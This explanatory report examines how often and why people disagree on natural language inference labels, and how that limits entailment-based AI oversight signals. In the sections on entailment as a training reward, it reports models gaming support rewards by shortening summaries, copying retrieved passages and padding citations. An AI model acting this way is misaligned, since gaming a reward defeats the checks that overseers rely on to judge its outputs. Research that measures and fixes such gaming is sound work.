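# Human disagreement about entailment and the limits it sets on AI oversight

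## What is an entailment judgment, and which oversight signals rest on one?

One text entails another when a reader of the first should conclude that the second is true. Researchers in language processing study entailment through a labelling task called natural language inference (NLI). A person or a program reads a premise and a hypothesis, then labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely correct given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely incorrect, and "neutral" otherwise.

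Many pairs are easy, but some divide readers almost evenly. One premise describes a sunrise in which "a person is gliding with a huge parachute attached to them". The hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, gathered 100 labels for this pair, of which 50 were entailment and 50 were neutral. Both readings make sense. Parachutes exist to bring people down safely, so a reader may judge that the hypothesis follows from the premise. But people also glide for fun, and the premise mentions no danger to escape from. Nobody chose contradiction, though it would suit a reader who thinks that gliding rules out falling.

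Such disagreements matter beyond linguistics because AI developers use entailment judgments as oversight signals, which are judgments, scores or labels that help train, check or correct an AI system. For example, a developer training a model to summarise news articles can check whether each article entails its summary and reward the model when it does.

### Two definitions of entailment

Under the stricter definition, which comes from logic, a premise p entails a hypothesis h if h is true in every possible world in which p is true. The parachute pair is probably neutral by this definition, since in some possible worlds the glider took off from a hill for pleasure and was never in danger. But the answer depends on what "falling to safety" means. As Pavlick and Kwiatkowski point out in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), the logical definition assumes fixed meanings,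 and language researchers have rarely if ever tested their systems against it.

It also has some odd consequences, which Korman, Mack and colleagues work through in *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018). A text that contradicts itself would entail everything, because it is true in no world. A set of axioms would entail every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved. "There are Algerians in Paris" would not entail "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could have ended up in another country. A person who reads that most of the passengers survived a crash will normally conclude that some died, but this would not be entailed either, because the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived.

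The working definition of entailment comes from Ido Dagan and colleagues, who organised public competitions called the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats the 2006 version: a text T entails a hypothesis H when people who read T would typically conclude that H is "most likely true". The definition assumes ordinary knowledge of the language and the world. The inference need not be certain, as an example in the first round's annotation guidelines shows. The guidelines appear in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), from PASCAL, the European research network behind the challenge. In the example, the text mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. In theory he could have lingered into 1994, but the pair still counts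 as entailment because the inference is very probable.

This second definition makes human judgment the standard. A whole crowd of readers can be wrong about a pair under the logical definition, but under the working definition the answer is whatever readers typically infer, with nothing further to check it against. If only 50 of 100 readers draw the inference, there is no typical response, so the working definition doesn't determine an answer.

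Korman and colleagues propose instead that T entails H if a typical reader would be justified in inferring H from T. Someone who reads that John entered a million-ticket raffle will infer that he most probably lost, but is not justified in concluding outright that he lost, so the text does not entail that he lost. They also define entailment relative to a group of readers. "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" entails "FeSO4·7H2O is green" for chemists but not for most other people. Under this definition a majority can again be wrong, but people still have to judge which inferences are justified. Researchers have argued over how strictly to define the task since the first challenge.

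A support judgment applies the same question to a source and a statement, often one that an AI system wrote. It is also called a judgment of faithfulness, groundedness or attribution. The standard is still a reader's judgment. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a claim c faithful to a document if a generic reader would affirm "According to the given doc, c is true". A claim fails if the document contradicts it or leaves it open, so the three NLI labels become two.

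### How annotators' votes become one label

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, SNLI, set the pattern for later datasets. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowdworkers the caption of a photo without the photo. Each worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. This produced about 570,000 sentence pairs. They used photo captions so that workers could assume both sentences in a pair described the same scene. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both describe the same event.

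For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers then chose a label without seeing the author's. A label with at least three of the five votes became the "gold label", which developers train and test against. Around 2% of the pairs had no majority label and got a dash instead. Williams, Nangia and Bowman followed the same procedure for MultiNLI, a corpus covering many genres of text, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017).

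In the first entailment challenge, the organisers discarded every pair on which two judges differed, roughly a fifth of the total, and then about 13% more that one organiser found controversial. Because of this filtering, the final dataset contains few disputes.

Majority voting keeps the pair, but the gold label doesn't show the disagreement. The parachute pair comes from SNLI, where it received three votes for entailment and two for neutral, so its gold label is entailment. A pair with all five votes for entailment gets the same label, so a program that learns from gold labels cannot tell which pair was disputed.

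### Measuring agreement

Entropy measures how evenly the labels of a single pair are spread. If p_i is the share of annotators who chose label i, then

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

For the parachute pair, the entropy is −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit. Full agreement gives 0, and an even three-way split gives about 1.58, the maximum for three labels.

Estimating entropy reliably takes many labels. In another SNLI pair from the data of Nie and colleagues, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." Its original five votes were also three for entailment and two for neutral, so both pairs had an entropy of 0.97 bits. With 100 votes, their entropies differ. The headphones pair received 93 votes for neutral and 7 for entailment, which gives it an entropy of 0.37 bits and puts its original majority label, entailment, in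 the minority.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators over a whole set of items and corrects for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. The two judges in the first entailment challenge agreed on roughly 80% of pairs, and about half of the pairs were true. Two people who guess "true" half the time agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of items, so κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, the figure the organisers report. If both judges instead mark 90% of statements as supported, as they might with a good AI system, chance agreement rises to 82%, and the same 80% observed agreement gives a kappa of −0.11. Fleiss' kappa, a related coefficient for more than two annotators, is 0.70 for SNLI.

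Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected from shuffling all the labels at random. If two annotators label ten pairs as entailed or not, differ on two of them, and use each label ten times between them, D_o is 0.2. Two labels drawn at random from the pool of twenty differ with probability 2 × 10 × 10 / (20 × 19), or 0.526, so α = 1 − 0.2 / 0.526 = 0.62. Alpha works for any number of annotators, even when some labels are missing. It can also weight a disagreement between entailment and contradiction more heavily than one between entailment and neutral.

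None of these coefficients separates careless annotators from careful ones who read a sentence differently.

### Reward models and scalable oversight

A reward model is a model that developers train on human judgments to score outputs, and its scores then steer the training of another model. The judgments usually come as comparisons: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from statistical work of the 1950s on paired comparisons, connects those choices to scores:

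P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The scores of the two answers are r_A and r_B. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 that A is preferred, a lead of 1 for A gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. If 70 people in 100 prefer A, the best-fitting lead is ln(0.7 / 0.3), about 0.85.

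Support judgments can supply the comparisons used to train and test reward models. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four language models answer 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, from retrieved passages, some of which lacked the needed evidence. Another language model judged whether each answer attempted the question or abstained, then graded the attempts as fully supported, partially supported, unsupported or contradicted by the passages, and also graded their correctness and completeness. The team used a fixed rule to turn the grades into 1,220 pairs of a better and a worse answer. When they repeated the labelling with other language models as judges, the same answer came out better in 91.7% of the pairs. This suggests that the choice of model as judge made little difference to the rankings, but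 the comparison was only among language models, and lawyers might rank the answers differently.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge well without help. Two well-known proposals are debate between models and splitting a task into smaller parts. In both, somebody still has to decide whether a piece of evidence or an argument supports a conclusion.

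### Entailment as a training reward

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) presents an early version of the method in its simplest form. It mainly uses XSum, a set of BBC news articles in which each article's first sentence serves as the summary of the rest. These summaries are poor examples of faithfulness because the first sentence often contains facts missing from the rest of the article.

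Training starts from a model that has already learned to summarise in the ordinary way. The model writes a summary of an article. An NLI classifier then takes the article as premise and the summary as hypothesis, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that it assigns to "entailment". A probability of 0.9 earns −0.11, 0.5 earns −0.69 and 0.01 earns −4.61, so confident failures cost far more than doubtful cases. This reward arrives once, at the end of the summary. At every word, a second term compares the probability that the starting model gave to that word with the probability that the current model gives it:

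reward = (1 − λ) × log P(entailment) + λ × log(P_start / P_current)

The second term penalizes drift from the starting model. Without it the model could collect reward by copying the article or by writing almost nothing. Roit and colleagues set λ to 0.1 or 0.2. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-reward summaries more likely, and the cycle repeats. No human looks at the summaries during training, but the classifier was trained earlier on human judgments of entailment.

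For the parachute pair, the reward depends on how the classifier learned to treat the readers' disagreement. A classifier that had learned to reproduce their split would assign entailment a probability of 0.5, which yields a reward of −0.69. One that had learned the majority label with full confidence would yield a reward near the maximum of zero.

With λ at 0.1, the share of summaries that the classifier marked as entailed rose from 64% to 95%, but the same classifier supplied the reward, so the rise alone proves little. Human raters also saw an improvement. In a sample of 100 articles, they judged 27% of the summaries attributable to the article before the training and 57% after it. They also rated the new summaries as more concise and better at picking out what mattered. Of the 39 summaries that a majority of raters still rejected, 28 contained a small addition such as a name or a role.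 One gave Kevin O'Malley's job as Irish ambassador, which was true but not in the article. The classifier had passed most of these, and Roit and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct errors the classifier misses. The smallest model they trained raised its entailment score in a simpler way, by cutting its summaries to half their normal length.

Recent systems use the same idea with different scoring. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains models on cardiac diagnosis and legal questions, with a reward that combines correctness, format and grounding. For grounding, an NLI classifier compares the model's reasoning with each section of the patient's record separately. Each section's score is P(entail) − P(contradict), and the reward uses the score furthest from zero. This score can't distinguish a classifier that is certain of neutral from one that is split evenly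 between entailment and contradiction, since both produce zero. On one small model, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and grounded rose from 32% to 62%, though groundedness was again measured with the score used in training. Diagnostic accuracy, which a separate language model judged, also improved.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can earn a higher support reward while its answers get worse. The models answer questions from retrieved passages, and the basic reward is the share of sentences in an answer that an automatic checker finds supported. A sentence copied from the passages nearly always passes. On one set of questions, a 9-billion-parameter model's reward rose from 87 to 99 out of 100, while the copied share of its text rose from 39% to 73%. Its answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and contained the right facts less often. A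 penalty for drift kept copying at its old level, but refusals more than doubled and more of the sentences added nothing beyond the question.

Their remedy is to score sentences one by one. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it instead of copying it, if it adds something to the question, and if the checker finds support for it. This cut the error rate of the model's own sentences by 38% in the median case, as measured by a judge not used in training, and human annotators confirmed the drop. The remedy addresses copying and empty sentences, but it still relies on the checker's judgment of what counts as support.

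Checking citations and reasoning steps also relies on entailment judgments. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical system that is rewarded when the observations it cites support its claims. A model can game this reward by attaching many observations to each claim in case one supports it, so the developers limited retrieval.

*GRACE* (2026) measures whether each reasoning step is faithful to the text the model is reasoning about. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on task scores alone raised its scores but lowered its faithfulness from 67.7 to 63.6 according to one of two automatic judges, and the other judge's ratings fell by a similar amount. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both task scores and faithfulness.

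*Beyond Correctness* (2025) applies a similar reward to search agents. It uses a small reward model to judge whether an agent's reasoning is faithful to what the agent retrieved, and this model matched human judgments 91% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Those figures compare the model with one set of human labels, so they don't measure how closely a second group of people would have matched the first.

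## How much do people disagree about entailment?

The five original votes on the headphones pair overstated how much people disagree about it, but five votes can also miss disagreement. If a quarter of all readers would reject the majority label, five readers picked at random will still all choose it 24% of the time (0.75⁵ = 0.237). Two teams have therefore collected dozens of judgments per pair. A third team had the same five people judge each statement twice, first against a caption and then against the photo the caption describes.

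### One group of readers or two

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski sampled 100 pairs from each of five inference datasets. These were SNLI, MultiNLI, news passages that experts had labelled for the second entailment challenge, a collection of common-sense inferences, and a set of mostly template-built tests of particular features of language. No sentence was longer than 20 words. Fifty crowdworkers rated each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". The middle was for a hypothesis that fitted the premise but did not follow from it. The slider's positions corresponded to numbers from −50 to 50, which the raters couldn't see.

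Some raters are careless, and even careful raters differ in how they use a slider. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski dropped 14 of the 509 workers because their ratings correlated unusually poorly with everyone else's, and another 37 because they had given too few usable ratings. They also dropped pairs with fewer than 15 remaining ratings, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They then rescaled each worker's ratings within each batch of 20 pairs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that workers who stayed near the middle of the slider could be compared with those who used the ends.

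Their test starts from what the ratings would look like if the disagreement were only noise. Raters who share one view of a pair should produce a single bell curve around it, wide if the pair is hard and narrow if it is easy. Raters who hold two or more different views should produce a mixture of curves. The density of a rating x under a mixture is

p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂N(x; μ₂, σ₂²) + …

Each N is a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ², and the weights w add up to 1.

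A mixture can always fit the ratings used to build it at least as well as a single curve can, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared the two models on other ratings. For each pair, they set 10 ratings aside and fitted both models to the rest. They scored each model by the log density it gave to the 10 held-out ratings, and averaged the scores over ten random splits. The procedure for fitting the mixture could also use just one curve if that was enough to fit the data.

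Suppose that half the raters of a pair cluster around −1 and half around +1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each cluster. The best single curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.04, and it gives a new rating of +1 a density of 0.24. The mixture gives that rating 0.66. But if the two clusters were an accident of sampling, new ratings would land near 0, and the mixture would predict them much worse than the single curve, with a density there of 0.005 compared with 0.38.

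For most pairs, the two models predicted equally well, which means the raters shared one view. Where the models differed, the mixture nearly always predicted better. In about 20% of pairs, the second curve had a weight above 0.2, and few pairs had a third curve with much weight. The answer to one divided pair depends on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. The answer to another depends on whether a person who "confesses that" something happened must be right that it happened.

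The 20% figure assumes that when raters agree, their ratings form a bell curve. But ratings that pile up near one end of the slider and trail off towards the middle are lopsided, and two curves can fit them better than one even if no rater holds an opposing view. Some of the 20% may therefore be agreement. The threshold also leaves out real minorities smaller than a fifth.

### A hundred labels per pair

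Nie and colleagues kept the usual three labels to compare a large crowd's verdicts with the original ones. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 464,500 labels, 100 for each item. It covers 1,514 pairs from SNLI, 1,599 from MultiNLI and 1,532 items from αNLI, a related task in which people choose which of two hypotheses better explains how a short story got from its beginning to its end. The SNLI and MultiNLI pairs are all ones on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed.

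Nie and colleagues screened crowdworkers with a set of easy pairs, on each of which more than 95% of 50 workers had chosen the same label. Researchers normally screen workers by how often they agree with one another, but that makes no sense in a study of disagreement. Newcomers had to label five easy pairs correctly before starting, and about 40% failed. More easy pairs were mixed at random among the real ones, and anyone who scored below 75% on them lost access to the task. The workers who stayed still got about 8% of the easy pairs wrong, so a split of 93 to 7 is little evidence of real disagreement.

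The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. In one MultiNLI pair, a man sees someone's hands cocking back a pair of pistols, and the hypothesis is "He had spotted Adrin preparing to fire his pistols." The original vote was three to two for neutral, but 94 of the 100 new annotators chose entailment. On other pairs, annotators remained as divided as before. One premise describes a group of men at a bar and a good-looking woman sitting there. The hypothesis is that the men didn't appreciate her figure, and 56 annotators chose contradiction while 44 chose neutral.

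These rates apply to pairs that Nie and colleagues picked because the first vote was close. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the MultiNLI one, each of which has about 10,000 pairs. Both figures are minimums, because nobody relabelled the pairs with four or five matching votes, and a few of those might have changed too.

Nie and colleagues tested whether the splits would recur by having a separate crowd give another 100 labels to each of 200 pairs from each set. The two crowds' label shares were nearly the same. On the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, they were 0.06 apart on SNLI and 0.07 apart on MultiNLI. The majority labels were less stable, matching on 94% of the SNLI pairs but only 86% of the MultiNLI pairs. For about one in seven of these MultiNLI pairs, then, the label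 treated as correct would depend on which 100 people were asked.

### How models score where people split

Nie and colleagues also sorted the pairs by entropy and tested nine language models of the time, including BERT and RoBERTa, against the majority of the 100 labels. Accuracy was about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement. It fell to around 50% on the pairs with the least agreement, where some models did no better than chance.

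Much of this fall is unavoidable. If 52% of all readers would choose entailment for a pair and 48% neutral, a random sample of 100 readers will favor neutral about 31% of the time and tie about 7% of the time. Even a model that predicted the exact split among all readers would therefore miss the recorded label of many such pairs.

Models have improved enormously since 2020, but their scores on these pairs have not risen much. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 recent models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI. The models matched the human majority on 71% to 85% of the SNLI pairs (81% on average) and 60% to 72% of the MultiNLI pairs (66% on average). In 2020, the large version of RoBERTa had reached 79% and 64% on the full sets. The comparison is a little unfair to the newer models, because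 RoBERTa had trained on more than 900,000 labelled pairs from the same two datasets, while the newer models got a prompt that asked for a one-word answer and did not define the labels.

The most capable models did not rank highest either. On MultiNLI, the small, older o4-mini ranked third and Claude Opus 5 thirteenth. Grok 4.6 ranked last on MultiNLI but first on αNLI.

These scores are better compared with those of a single annotator. Li and colleagues' error figures imply that two random annotators give different labels to 45% of the MultiNLI pairs and 34% of the SNLI pairs, so one annotator matches the majority, on average, on at most about 71% of the MultiNLI pairs and 80% of the SNLI pairs. A typical current model therefore agrees with the majority about as often as a single annotator does. Higher scores are possible, but the second crowd's 86% on MultiNLI came from pooling the votes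 of 100 people.

Recent results also show that models diverge most from people where people disagree most. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 of the MultiNLI pairs to nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 51 pairs, none of the nine models chose the human majority's label. Of these pairs, 36 were in the third of the sample with the most human disagreement and only 5 were in the third with the least. Making the spread of the models' votes match that of the human votes would require moving 19% of the votes to other labels in the least disputed third and 35% in the most disputed third.

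Reasoning at length before answering does not reliably help either. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of seven open reasoning models before and after they wrote out their reasoning. On SNLI, all seven agreed with the human majority more often afterwards, with final agreement between 75% and 78%. On MultiNLI, five agreed with it less often afterwards, and final agreement across all seven was between 61% and 69%.

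### The effect of added context

The disagreement in all these figures may arise because isolated sentences leave out details, which readers fill in differently. If so, more context should reduce it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this with sentences from Wikipedia. They made each hypothesis by replacing one word of a sentence with a related word, such as its opposite or the name of a broader category. Some raters saw only the two words, some saw the two sentences, and some saw the whole paragraph followed by the altered sentence.

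Raters disagreed more when they saw more context. The average variance of their rescaled ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. One item replaced "boating" with "picnicking". Raters who saw only the words mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve a picnic. Those who read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal split into a larger group with ratings near contradiction and a smaller one with ratings near neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suspect that people who see only the words rely on a shared default meaning, while people who read a paragraph guess at what the writer had in mind.

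They call the experiment exploratory and point out a confound. A paragraph takes more mental effort than a word, and overloaded raters would give more scattered ratings even if they all understood the text the same way. But that scatter should widen a single bell curve without adding a second one. On held-out ratings, the mixture's advantage over the single curve was 0.11 for words, 0.21 for sentences and 0.22 for paragraphs. So raters split into more distinct groups when the context grew from a word to a sentence. Going from sentences to paragraphs raised the variance but did not significantly change the mixture's advantage, which is the pattern mental load alone would produce. The evidence that context increases disagreement is therefore weak beyond the sentence level, though there is no sign at any level that context reduces it.

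SNLI allows another test, because the photos behind its captions are available. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) used 225 pairs labeled neutral in SNLI. The same five people judged each hypothesis first against the caption and later, after other items, against the photo. Each time they gave a label, a one-sentence explanation and a confidence score from 1 to 6. The resulting dataset, VariNLI-VE, has 2,250 judgments.

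The photos changed the majority label for about half the hypotheses without reducing disagreement. Mean entropy was 0.47 bits with captions and 0.54 with photos, a difference of 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.15), so a modest rise is plausible but any fall was probably very small. Disagreement decreased on 63 hypotheses and increased on 85. It stayed the same on the other 77, although on 27 of those all five annotators switched from one shared label to another.

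Some disagreements remain whether annotators see a caption or the photo it describes. Three people said they could not tell whether a dog playing with a football was happy, and two inferred that it was. Each gave the same label for the caption and the photo. In other cases, annotators disagreed only after seeing the photo. From the caption "A man, a gun, and a dog", all five agreed that the man might or might not be a hunter posing with his dog. After they saw the photo, two chose contradiction because he was shooting, not posing, one chose entailment because he was hunting, and two stayed with neutral.

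Annotators could change their minds about the evidence without changing their labels. Riedler and colleagues compared the paired explanations for the 170 hypotheses on which the amount or make-up of disagreement had changed. In 157 of the 850 comparisons, the annotator had kept the label but given a different reason for it.

Annotators were fairly confident even when they disagreed. Their mean confidence was 5.4 out of 6 when all five agreed, compared with 4.7 for captions and 4.8 for photos when they split three to two. If the splits came mainly from guessing, confidence should have dropped much further.

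The lack of a reduction is more striking because the photos often supplied the missing fact. Riedler and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that, according to an earlier relabelling, the photo made a third of them true and a third false. Their study is small, and it does not cover pairs originally labelled entailment or contradiction. Most of the 21 annotators were not native speakers of English. Three had co-written the paper, but leaving them out did not change the main findings.

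Photos were harder for models too. Thirteen vision-language models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, matched the annotators' majority on 70% to 91% of the captions but only 45% to 62% of the photos. On both captions and photos, the models tended to score lower where the annotators disagreed more.

### Disagreement in ordinary, unselected pairs

ChaosNLI's SNLI and MultiNLI pairs are much more contentious than typical pairs in those datasets. Nie and colleagues selected pairs whose original labels had a three-to-two or similarly narrow majority, which were about 15% of the SNLI development set and 16% of the MultiNLI development set. In a pilot, they also collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy of the new labels was 0.31, about what 94 or 95 matching votes in 100 would give. For the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, the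 average was 0.80, about what 76 matching votes in 100 would give.

Still, the original votes are not a direct measure of the contested share. Some narrow majorities came about by chance, as with the pistols, and some real disputes looked like agreement. If readers are evenly divided between two labels, five of them will vote four to one or five to nothing 37.5% of the time, and ChaosNLI would have left out a pair with that vote.

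A minimum for MultiNLI follows from Kohli's sample, in which at least 80% of annotators agreed on only 179 of 1,000 ChaosNLI pairs. Applied to all 1,599, that rate leaves about 1,310 pairs on which more than a fifth of annotators dissented. They make up 13% of the development set, before counting any disputes among the pairs that ChaosNLI left out. The other estimates use different definitions but are not far away:

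| Pairs | What counts as contested | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI development set | Fewer than 80 of 100 annotators chose the same label | At least 13% |
| SNLI development set | No more than three of the five original annotators agreed | About 17% |
| 496 pairs from five datasets, rated on a slider | A second group of raters had a weight above 0.2 | About 20% |
| 225 neutral SNLI pairs, judged from captions | No more than three of five annotators agreed | 23% |

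So between one in eight and one in four pairs are contested. Published labels may be less dependable than this suggests. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski divided their slider into three equal bands and used the most popular band as the label, which matched the published label for 79% of their SNLI pairs and 71% of their MultiNLI pairs. Some of the mismatches must come from converting slider ratings into labels, and the figures are rough because they are based on 100 pairs per dataset.

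"Ordinary" here also means typical of a dataset. The crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI were trying to write clear cases of each label. Someone writing a summary or a legal answer isn't trying to do that, so the share of disputed statements in those texts could be quite different.

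## Why do they disagree, and how much of it is error?

Researchers call it human label variation when annotators choose different labels for valid reasons. An annotation error is a label that an annotator chose by mistake, such as by misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button, and would withdraw on reflection. Votes alone can't separate the two, because either can produce a 60–40 split. Researchers have therefore looked for causes of disagreement in the sentences, asked annotators for their reasons, and later asked whether they still accept those reasons.

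### Ten causes of disagreement

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) examines 450 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI and another 60 that had no majority label. It identifies ten causes that could divide readers, grouped into three classes. The meaning of the sentences may be uncertain, the annotation guidelines may leave a question open, or annotators may have habits that others don't share. The table gives the number of ChaosNLI pairs with each cause. Some pairs have more than one.

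| Class | Cause | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence meaning | An inference is likely but not certain | Sir James nods when someone calls a thing absurd. Does he think it absurd? | 165 |
| Sentence meaning | A word is vague or has several senses | Technology advances in waves. Do electronics? | 124 |
| Sentence meaning | The premise suggests something without stating it | One village sells some of the most authentic papyrus. Do other places sell it too? | 24 |
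| Sentence meaning | The text is garbled or incomplete | "profit rather". Has our profit been poor? | 22 |
| Sentence meaning | The premise takes something for granted | "What changed?" Could it be that nothing did? | 12 |
| Guidelines | The two sentences may not refer to the same thing | Nur Jahan's father was prime minister. Was her husband? | 75 |
| Guidelines | The hypothesis is a question | Does "What is the place of virtue?" follow from "Where is art?" | 15 |
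| Guidelines | The time in question is unclear | Certain people cannot restrict a product's release once it is out. Can they restrict it at all? | 12 |
| Annotator behavior | Some people let small additions pass | Most of a company's hospital beds are empty. Did a report say so? | 51 |
| Annotator behavior | Shared words make the sentences seem equivalent | A claim sounds convincing when certain townsfolk make it. Do they find it convincing? | 8 |

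Uncertain meaning makes up 68% of the causes in the table, gaps in the guidelines 20%, and annotators' habits 12%.

Annotators disagreed about one pair because the word "many" is vague. The speaker complains that a venue, probably a stadium, isn't large enough and that it squeezed in about 40,000 people. The hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people." Forty thousand is a lot of people, but perhaps not for a stadium. Three of the original annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction.

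The guidelines don't settle how to label the pair about Nur Jahan. In the premise her father served as Mughal Prime Minister, and in the hypothesis her husband did. The label is contradiction if both sentences must be about the same office-holder, but neutral if the two men could have served at different times. Of 100 annotators, 45 chose neutral and 31 chose contradiction. The other 24 chose entailment, which is hard to defend on any reading, so the disagreement probably includes both valid variation and error.

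Whether annotators accept a small addition depends on what it is and where it comes. In the pair about hospital beds, the hypothesis repeats the premise and adds "said the report" at the end, and 97 of 100 annotators accepted it as entailed. Only 32 accepted a hypothesis that added "American" to a remark about current history, and 7 accepted one that added "all year round" to a statement about hiring windsurfing equipment. An entailment classifier trained on such labels may learn the same tolerance. Most of the summaries that were still faulty after Roit and colleagues' training contained a small addition of this kind.

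In *From Disagreement to Understanding*, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) sort the ten causes by whether the resulting disagreement is worth keeping. They treat uncertain meaning as real ambiguity, and gaps in the guidelines as a fault that clearer instructions can usually fix. They accept that readers genuinely differ in how far they tolerate small additions, but think that being swayed by shared words is more likely an error. Error would then be very rare, since shared words were a cause in only 8 of the 450 pairs. But this count covers only causes found in the text, so it leaves out lapses of attention, which can happen on any pair. Jayaweera and Dorr also point out that no established method separates disagreement due to ambiguity from disagreement due to the guidelines or the annotators.

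Annotators sometimes agree even when a pair contains a possible cause of disagreement. For example, 82 of 100 annotators inferred that electronics advance in waves, although the premise mentions only technology in general. At least 80 annotators chose the same label for 18% of the pairs with a vague word and for 13% of those with a likely but uncertain inference.

Jiang and de Marneffe also noticed that a split vote can reflect either shared uncertainty or different readings of the text. In the pair about Sir James, 63 annotators chose entailment and 35 chose neutral. All of them may have thought that he probably agreed, and differed only on whether "probably" was enough for entailment. The vote would then roughly measure their shared degree of belief. In the pair about the product release, a reader who thinks of the time after the release will be sure that the hypothesis is true, while a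 reader who thinks of the time before it can't tell. The vote then measures how many people chose each reading, not how confident they were.

### The reasons annotators give

Jiang and de Marneffe inferred these causes from the sentences, without access to the annotators. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) instead asked 48 native English speakers to label 122 MultiNLI pairs and explain every label they chose. At least ten people labeled each pair, and they could choose more than one label. The resulting dataset, LiveNLI, has 1,415 explanations.

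The explanations broadly supported the earlier list of causes, but the two analyses often assigned different causes to the same pair (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.30). Linguists can identify possible reasons for readers to disagree about a sentence, but they are not very good at telling which of them caused the disagreement.

The explanations also revealed a new cause of disagreement, which is that annotators were often answering different questions about the same hypothesis. In one pair, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The hypothesis is that he has a very large following among pundits because of this stance. Some annotators considered whether "most pundits" amounts to a very large following. Others assumed that he had such a following and considered whether his stance on air strikes explained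 it. The labels were 40% entailment, 30% neutral and 30% contradiction. This cause appeared in 28 of the 122 pairs, making it the third most common.

Annotators in LiveNLI gave sensible reasons for departing from labels that had been unanimous. In one example, the premise says that a museum displays some wax models, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. All five original annotators chose neutral, but entailment got 23% of the vote in LiveNLI. One annotator argued that many people visit museums, so thousands probably see the models.

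Only six responses, on three pairs, showed that the annotator had misread a sentence. This is a minimum, since someone can misread a sentence and still write a plausible explanation. Writing an explanation probably also makes people read more carefully than they would if they only clicked a label.

### The same label for different reasons

Annotators can agree on a label while disagreeing about what the sentences mean. In another LiveNLI pair, a speaker complains about being sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators chose contradiction. One reasoned that the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. The other reasoned that a person who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer. The first annotator read the sentences as competing descriptions of one complaint, while the second inferred something about the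 speaker's tastes. Jiang and colleagues call this within-label variation and found 16 cases of it, about 13% of the dataset.

*LiTEx* (2025) gives a much higher figure. Of 1,002 SNLI pairs, 61% had explanations of more than one type. The share was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral. The explanations come from e-SNLI, in which three people explained each pair's label. *LiTEx* sorts them into eight types. Six are based on the text, such as comparing the meanings of two words or pointing out that the premise doesn't mention something, and two are based on knowledge of the world.

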